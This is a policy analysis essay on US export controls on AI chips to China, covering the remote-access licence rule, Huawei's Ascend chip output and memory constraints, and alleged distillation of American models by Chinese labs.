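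The main provision is an end-use control, which restricts a sale because of what the buyer will do with the goods. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre anywhere outside the United States that supplies "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is there. The control also covers indirect access, such as subletting. Officials will decide applications case by case. They presume denial when a Chinese company wants to buy the same chips for its own data centre abroad, so the rule leaves them more freedom to approve a rental than a purchase.

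"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, added up across a data centre or a group of "linked" data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit.

The control depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. An operator that first serves other customers and later takes on a large Chinese one needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

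Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have obvious grounds to object.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products an app shows each user, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on such systems.

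The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion too high there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, but they still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from those countries. Japan is not on the list, so only the end-use control applies to Tencent's supplier there.

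BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export controls on the parameters of advanced AI models.

### What a company can train below the threshold

The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to:

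12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let most countries import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts this at roughly 50,000 H100s, about 66 times the new threshold. The threshold is even tighter for newer chips. At a TPP of 60,000 each, 200 B300s reach it, but they do the work of only about 500 H100s when training with 8-bit numbers.

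DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800 chip-hours to train V3. The same run would take about 153 days on 758 H100s, which are as fast at arithmetic as H800s. The table lists the times for other training runs, assuming each chip works at the speed DeepSeek measured for V3.

| Training run | Size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero and R1, including data preparation | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
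| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pretraining | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3, all training | 2.788 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | just over a year |
| Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models | 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 54 years |

If the chips ran at 40 per cent of the H100's top speed on 8-bit numbers, they would work about twice as fast, and training Grok 4 would take 26 years. At either speed, a company cannot train a current frontier model from scratch on the chips it may rent without a licence from one data centre.

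Such a company can still do a lot of reinforcement learning (RL). It could repeat DeepSeek's work on R1 in just over a week, starting from a base model that anyone can download. Xiaomi's RL run for MiMo-V2.6 cost $2.6 million. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, that would pay for about 360,000 chip-hours, or 75 days on 200 B300s. The comparison is rough, since Xiaomi may have used other chips and paid less for them, but it suggests that a serious agent-training run can fit under the threshold.

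The choice of chip affects how much RL is possible, because TPP does not measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so a company could also rent 758 H200s, which together read from memory more than twice as fast as 200 B300s. The H20 was useful for RL because of its memory speed, which BIS has again left out of the threshold.

BIS writes that the rule keeps chips out of data centres with enough computing power to train or run advanced models. If frontier training were the only concern, BIS could have set the limit much higher, because performing 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 16,000 H100s, 21 times as many as the threshold allows. Tan had suggested closely examining licence applications only for clusters large enough for frontier-scale training. The lower limit affects a much larger share of ordinary business. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom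 hit by US chip controls* that it covers almost any AI data centre.

There are two good reasons for a low limit. It makes a large training run harder to split among several providers, and it allows for improvements in algorithms, which make any fixed limit less strict over time even if no one evades it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations will need a ninth as many in two years, and 758 H100s could train it in a little over one year instead of eleven.

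### Ways around the rule

Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues noted in December 2026. The new rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and chips installed in the United States never leave the country. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably already rent chips there, but prefer other countries because the US government can more easily watch what they do in its own. US intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud companies about their foreign customers. A company with no better option might accept that, and Tan warned that blocking only rentals abroad would push customers towards renting in the United States.

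A company could also split the work among providers. Renting 750 H100s from each of 21 unconnected data centres would give it 15,750. If these worked together as well as a single cluster, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. In pretraining they would work less well, because the chips must constantly exchange results. But a July 2026 study from the research institute RAND, summarized in *Weekly*, found that methods for training one model across distant data centres had "matured rapidly" since 2023.

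If a customer connected its rented sites for such a run, they might count as "linked" data centres under the rule. But each provider would see only its own part of the run and might not have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. RL is easier to split across sites because the attempts at tasks can be produced at separate sites.

Customers can also use anonymous shell companies to hide their owners and virtual private networks to hide their location, as Tan mentions. The rule requires data centres to look for indirect Chinese ownership, but a shell company's records may not reveal it. Authorities in three countries have looked into Megaspeed, a large company with a known office and known founders, without establishing where all its chips went. A small cloud operator has far less power to investigate a new customer.

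The exemption for recommender systems creates a different problem, because a provider has to know what a customer is running on the chips as well as who the customer is. Chips that a company rents to rank videos can also train a language model. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical means. Unless providers check, or BIS makes them do so as a condition of a licence, they have to rely on what the customer tells them.

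All these methods take time and money, and the largest Chinese companies would find them hardest to use. A cluster of 35,000 H100e would be hard to pass off as a small customer's, and a listed company like Tencent risks losing access to other American technology if it is caught. The rule should therefore reduce large rentals by well-known companies much more than scattered rentals by obscure ones.

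The US Government Accountability Office has found that BIS already struggles to check hardware exports. In practice, BIS has to rely on companies and foreign governments to enforce the rule out of fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips.

### The first weeks

Companies reacted quickly, and some went beyond what the rule requires. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report cited by Nanos and colleagues. The rule allows such shipments with a licence and exempts many American buyers. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Banks, which can decide a loan is too risky without knowing whether BIS would detect a violation, had put loans for related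 projects on hold.

Other operators looked for new customers. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) quoted the chief executive of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, as saying that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". On the company's index, the price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The fall is modest, perhaps because demand elsewhere is strong or because existing Chinese customers can stay until February. If American companies take over the capacity, the rule will move computing power from Chinese developers to their competitors.

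Moonshot AI illustrates how much Chinese laboratories depend on rented chips. It usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects this to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. The same report says the rule could further delay the next model from its competitor Z.ai, which was already behind schedule.

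Moonshot's estimate is plausible. If computing power sets the pace of its releases, a doubling of the interval between them implies that about half of that power is abroad. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a lab that loses half its chips and cannot buy more would take nearly eight months to make up the loss. If its remaining computing power also grew fivefold a year, it would take about three months. Under these assumptions, the rule would slow Moonshot considerably but not stop it.

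However, the estimate comes from anonymous sources and is for the loss of all overseas access. Moonshot can still rent small amounts without a licence, and BIS could approve larger ones. Existing providers also have until February to get a licence, so by early December the rule's full effect had not appeared in any major Chinese model.

### Reactions abroad and in Congress

The rule puts projects in Malaysia that depend on Chinese demand at risk. The country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The Business Times reported that the Malaysian government planned to alert data centres to companies on American blacklists. Singapore was more reserved and said it was studying the details, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar,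 2026).

Some opponents of cloud controls think they will drive such countries to Chinese suppliers. Vetting every customer adds to data centres' costs, and Tan notes that they may prefer chips that do not require it. China is short of AI chips for its own use and can hardly supply the region in large numbers yet, so the risk is greater for the 2030s than for the next year or two. Nvidia argues that access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of controls reply that rented chips help Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones and make Beijing less dependent on buying chips, which weakens Washington's position in negotiations.

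Beijing has strong means of retaliation. In 2025, China's commerce ministry announced sweeping limits on rare earth exports, partly because Washington had extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies and partly in response to American tariffs. Both sides later suspended these measures. China still makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. Before the rule, some analysts therefore advised Washington to keep cloud controls in reserve, since it could use the threat only once. Asia Times reported that Chinese access to data centres in Southeast Asia was expected to be on the agenda for the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi at the White House in September 2026. Washington can no longer hold the rule in reserve, having issued it in November, but it can still trade licences for concessions.

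Congress may go further by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand the legal definition of an export to include remote access. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. The act would give BIS power over data centres inside the United States as well as abroad, and cloud companies that broke its rules could face civil and criminal penalties. It would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote the regulations.

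The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the current version by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers were trying in November to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill. The act had not become law by early December, so Chinese companies could keep using data centres in the United States.

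## Training on Huawei's Chinese-made chips

A Chinese company that trains its models on Chinese chips needs neither an American licence nor a data centre abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips provide about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that China produces domestically. Washington and its allies can limit this supply only indirectly, through the foreign machines, memory and manufacturing services that Huawei uses. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, but Chinese companies have begun to train large models on domestic chips from start to finish.

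### Making an AI chip

An AI chip has one or more logic dies, which are pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and memory that supplies them with data. A factory called a foundry makes the dies by printing circuits on a silicon wafer, a process called lithography, and then cutting up the wafer. US rules bar TSMC, which makes Nvidia's dies, from making advanced dies for Huawei, so Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

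Export controls keep the most precise lithography machines, ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) models, out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

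Defects cause the most trouble in large dies. If they fall at random, the share of dies that have none, known as the yield, is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres and a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work, and Nvidia's are about that size. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, which would yield 18 per cent. For the Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres, which would yield 35 per cent. It gave up speed in return: the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C.

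High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies connected by copper-filled vertical holes. In the last stage, packaging, a company mounts the logic dies and the HBM on a slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires connecting them. China is strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have outsourced it there for decades. Export controls on the tools for these steps are uneven. Exporting machines that fill the holes with copper requires a licence. The controls on machines that etch the holes cover Lam Research of the United States but not its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. Most bonding machines are uncontrolled.

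The lithography controls also have gaps. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or not at all, so Chinese companies can stock up in the meantime. One ASML machine still on sale to some SMIC plants in September 2025 could make dies of the 910C's class. Huawei has also started building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing in 2022.

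### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Huawei got much of what it needed for its early Ascend chips from abroad. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Many of them went through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own. Investigators who took an Ascend 910B apart found a die that matched Sophgo's design. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company and values its 2024 purchases at roughly $500 million. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it has obeyed the rules.

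SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. These chips contain roughly 2 million dies, one in each 910B and two in each 910C. TSMC's dies alone could have supplied all of these chips, so outsiders cannot tell from Huawei's sales how many dies SMIC was able to make.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can set the presumption aside if the designer is on an approved list, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a restricted AI chip. Patel and colleagues consider the screening too weak. They believe Huawei still gets network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies, though they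 do not publish proof.

Chinese companies legally stockpiled memory on an even larger scale. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with full compliance due on 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Including earlier deliveries and those from other suppliers, China accumulated about 13 million. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

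Some HBM still reaches China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an investigation by The Information into one route. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. One smuggler therefore designs processors too weak to be worth using in a data centre. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them and ship the packages to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them to the mainland in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw away the processors. Many stacks crack or warp on the way.

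TechRadar noted that the investigation relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, seizures or company names. But the prices suggest a severe shortage. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The smallest version of the Ascend 950 with HBM needs four stacks, which would cost about $16,000 at that price. Epoch AI assumes that a whole 950 sells for around $20,000.

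Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory and told others that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 960DT is due in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is twice as much as the largest Ascend 950 has, so each chip will use more of the scarce supply.

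### Huawei's output in 2026

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The memory shortage led Huawei to make two versions. The 950PR uses a slower type of memory that the Chinese company CXMT can make in quantity, and its bandwidth is 1,600 gigabytes per second. The 950DT uses HBM and has a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's.

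Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production for 2026 by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's own plans. Adjusted for speed, those chips come to about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million much faster chips, totalling 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. It would reach 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The smuggling figure is the weakest part of the calculation because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

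Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei's output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. Huawei's overall share would fall because its foreign memory runs out, but its production with Chinese HBM would grow. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM come to about 120,000 H100e, or half a per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support nearly 1 million H100e, an eightfold increase, while Nvidia's output grows to almost 100 million. The forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, which are half of this year's units. Huawei has no plans to make more of them, but it could change those plans, so its output could exceed 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

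The gap between the two companies is the product of two ratios:

compute gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total compute is nearly 200 times Huawei's. In 2028 the ratios are about 11 and 9, and the total is about 100 times Huawei's. Chinese memory makers would have greatly narrowed the gap in HBM supply by then, but Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte would have grown. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply to it in 2028, an amount Epoch AI considers implausible, it would produce only 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

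Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips with its fastest connections, while Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384, and a Huawei system due at the end of 2026 will join 8,192. In the larger system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well it works. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, but Nvidia is expected to do so two years earlier with denser dies.

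According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has Ascend 910B and 910C chips with a combined capacity of about 81,000 H100e. The site cost $6.4 billion and should grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Epoch AI used satellite images of its cooling towers to estimate when each building began operating. The site has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and uses more than twice as much power per H100e.

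Horinger has 7 per cent of the compute of the largest American site, which is still enough for a large training run. Huawei has reported using about 30 per cent of its chips' top speed in such a run. At that rate, the whole site could perform 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 48 days. That number of operations is Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models. Two to four months is more realistic, allowing for breakdowns and restarts. A run the size of Grok 4's would take five times as long.

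### Forecasts that disagree

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make 1 million Ascend chips in 2026. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to that. Huawei reached a higher total by using the last of its stockpile and making the 950PR, which has a type of memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for RL and for running models at scale.

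SemiAnalysis and the Council on Foreign Relations disagree about what limits Huawei's chip production. The Council points to SMIC, which it says cannot make better dies without better machines, and suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910s. SemiAnalysis thinks the limit is memory. It estimates that SMIC can make plenty of dies, and that with enough memory Huawei could have produced over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. If Huawei does ship a million 950s this year, SemiAnalysis will have been right that SMIC can make dies in large numbers, because most of the 950s' dies come from SMIC, though the Council would still be right about the quality of those dies.

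The estimates agree that Huawei is far behind Nvidia. In the Council's high scenario, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its output still falls from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress's estimate of how much new compute the United States and China would get in 2026 supports this conclusion.

Optimists about Chinese chips have offered fewer numbers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", while the company was trying to keep its Chinese market. The Chinese broker Citic Securities expects domestic chips to meet the needs of more large models in 2027, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). That forecast is about how many developers will use the chips, and it could come true even if Huawei's share of world output falls.

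The more serious optimistic case, made by one contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, is that China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030 if it learns to build EUV machines while American companies run short of electricity. In Epoch AI's high scenario for 2030, China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but up to 20 times Huawei's output today.

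### Running models is easier than training them

A report that a laboratory "uses" Huawei's Ascend chips can refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) or inference, which means running a finished model. The chips are better suited to inference and to generating a model's attempts during RL than to pretraining. The first two depend mainly on memory bandwidth, while in pretraining one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others.

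*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that it takes two of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs to match the memory of one GB300, a current Nvidia chip, and about three to match it for inference. Large training runs require eight to ten, because communication delays and failures waste more of the Ascends' time. Training on Ascends is also harder because CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, is far less mature. Epoch AI found that over 90 per cent of 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 had trained on Western chips.

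DeepSeek tried to train a planned model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips, and SemiAnalysis says the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model.

DeepSeek adapted V4, its efficient 2026 model, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported that some of V4's training had also run on them, but neither company said which stage. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for further training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter version (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team started from a finished model, so the announcement doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to pretrain it.

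The best evidence about DeepSeek comes from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2026 he answered investors' questions, and a transcript leaked. Bloomberg reported that he was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that the transcript is genuine. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for inference and calculates that the chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its later training. For pretraining, at eight to ten Ascends per GB300, they would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's chips.

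DeepSeek has since published its software for running models on Ascend. Industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) say it also plans to train its next model, V5, on the chips. If that training succeeded, it would be strong evidence that Huawei had fixed the problems that stopped R2.

### Models trained from scratch on Chinese chips

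Other companies have already done full training runs. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on Chinese chips, including GLM-Image from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). GLM-Image generates pictures and is far smaller than a frontier language model, so it shows that the software works but is little evidence about large runs. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which the state-owned company China Telecom wrote with Huawei, describes models with 105 billion to over a trillion parameters trained entirely on clusters of thousands of Ascend chips. In December 2026, ByteDance said that it had pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

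The largest claimed training run is Meituan's. In June 2026 the company said it had trained LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model designed for coding agents, from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips. It did not name the chipmaker, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan reports in its model card that no error forced it to restart pretraining from an earlier point.

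Cunningham checked whether this was possible. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters per token and trained on 35 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meituan said each accelerator had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes, which suggests they were 64-gigabyte Ascend 910Bs or something similar. If the chips ran at 30 per cent of their top speed and lost some time to failures, the work would take 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. The account is consistent, but Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked.

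The identity of the chips is also uncertain. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that outsiders have inferred that Meituan used Ascend 910Cs from technical clues, including 64 gigabytes of memory per die. Each 910C contains two such dies, so if Meituan counted dies rather than chips, its cluster had only about 25,000 complete chips, but its total speed would be the same.

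LongCat-2.0 is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company can pretrain a model of V4-Pro's size without Nvidia chips. Its training used about 10²⁵ operations, and the same cluster would need around eleven months to perform 10²⁶. In independent tests, the model performed close to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below frontier models.

Cunningham estimates that pretraining a stronger model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do this in about seven weeks. But the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a laboratory uses to develop a model, so he thinks developing a model like K3 would take 50,000 to 100,000 chips for most of a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. That is enough to develop three to six such models if nobody uses the chips for anything else, but Huawei's customers also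 need them to serve users.

Agents add to the demand for these chips. The 950PR, with its slower memory, is suited to reading long prompts. It is less suited to writing the long attempts that RL requires, because it has less than half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H20. The shortage of HBM therefore limits China's agent training more than one would expect from the count of 1.5 million Ascends.

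### Do the controls speed up China's self-reliance?

Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Laboratories that have to use Huawei's chips find and fix the faults in its software. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which better software attracts more developers, whose work improves the next chip. DeepSeek's published Ascend code is an early example, because other laboratories can now use it. The same reasoning applies to chipmaking machines, because Chinese toolmakers gain the customers that foreign suppliers have to turn away. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with ties to Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion.

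Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. Its 2017 plan for AI named hardware as a weakness, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule. This does not completely answer the critics, since Washington had already begun to restrict Huawei by 2019, and the controls may have made Beijing pursue the same goal more urgently. Private companies' preferences have probably changed more than Beijing's. Before the controls, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, and few developers had a reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software.

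The effect on Huawei also depends on the type of control. A ban on Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, but Huawei already has more customers than chips, so extra demand does little to raise its output in the short term. Controls on machines and memory limit the output itself. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Patel and colleagues, which suggests that these controls hurt. Chinese developers still feel the shortage. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave his firm's new model M4 a score of 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

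So far, the controls seem to have increased China's effort more than its output. That could change as the effort produces results. The most important figures to watch are the number of wafers CXMT turns into HBM, the share of HBM stacks that work, and SMIC's yield on the 950's dies. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's monthly HBM capacity to grow from 30,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

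Huawei's output should be measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), because a large number of slow chips can hide a falling share of computing power. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's output will grow more than fourfold between 2026 and 2028. To keep its present share of almost 4 per cent, Huawei would need to make about 3.8 million H100e in 2028. If it did so with Chinese memory, critics would have a strong case that the controls had built up a competitor. Output near 1 million H100e would mean the controls on chipmaking machines and memory were still holding Huawei back.

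A state that only wants to reach a fixed level of ability needs far less computing power. The Ascend chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 have, on paper, over seven times the combined speed of the 16,000 H100s needed for a three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations.

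## Training on the outputs of American models

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a more capable one (the teacher). A developer with too few chips can use it to benefit from computing that an American laboratory has already done. Laboratories everywhere distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and DeepSeek did the same when it trained smaller models on the answers it had collected for R1. The dispute is over allegations that Chinese companies used closed American models as teachers, through fraudulent accounts and in breach of the owners' terms of service.

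### How distillation saves compute

A student learns from a teacher's answer as it learns from any other text, by predicting each token from the ones before. Training lowers this quantity:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token. Each token of the answer adjusts the student slightly. In RL, a long attempt may earn only one reward, and the developer must first pay to run the attempt.

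The teacher model has already done the work of finding a good answer, and that work is greatest for agentic tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A student model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in about one in 194 attempts (0.9⁵⁰), while a teacher that is right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 61 per cent. If the student made 16 attempts at each such task, it would fail all 16 on 92 per cent of the tasks, and under DeepSeek's GRPO method it would learn nothing from those tasks.

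A record of the teacher model completing a task gives the student model the full sequence of searches, commands and corrections that led to success. The example overstates the difference, because real agents recover from some mistakes, but it shows why a laboratory short of chips would want such records more than ordinary questions and answers. Developers can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts or to write practice tasks for RL.

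Distillation cannot supply the base model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which US agencies say was trained partly on Claude's outputs, still needed a very large pretraining run. A student model trained only to imitate its teacher is also unlikely to surpass it. Reinforcement learning can improve the student further, but this also requires chips. And a developer can only distil models it can access, so it has to wait for American laboratories to release their latest ones.

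### The accusations

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. Anthropic made further accusations in June and September. The table gives its main counts, where an exchange is one request and its reply.

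| Disclosed | Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The June figure covers April to June and comes from a letter to US senators, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The September figure is part of a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, so adding the two Alibaba figures could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also accused Xiaomi, according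 to 93.5 The Lloyd. If that accusation is true, the published cost of Xiaomi's RL run may leave out some of what went into its models.

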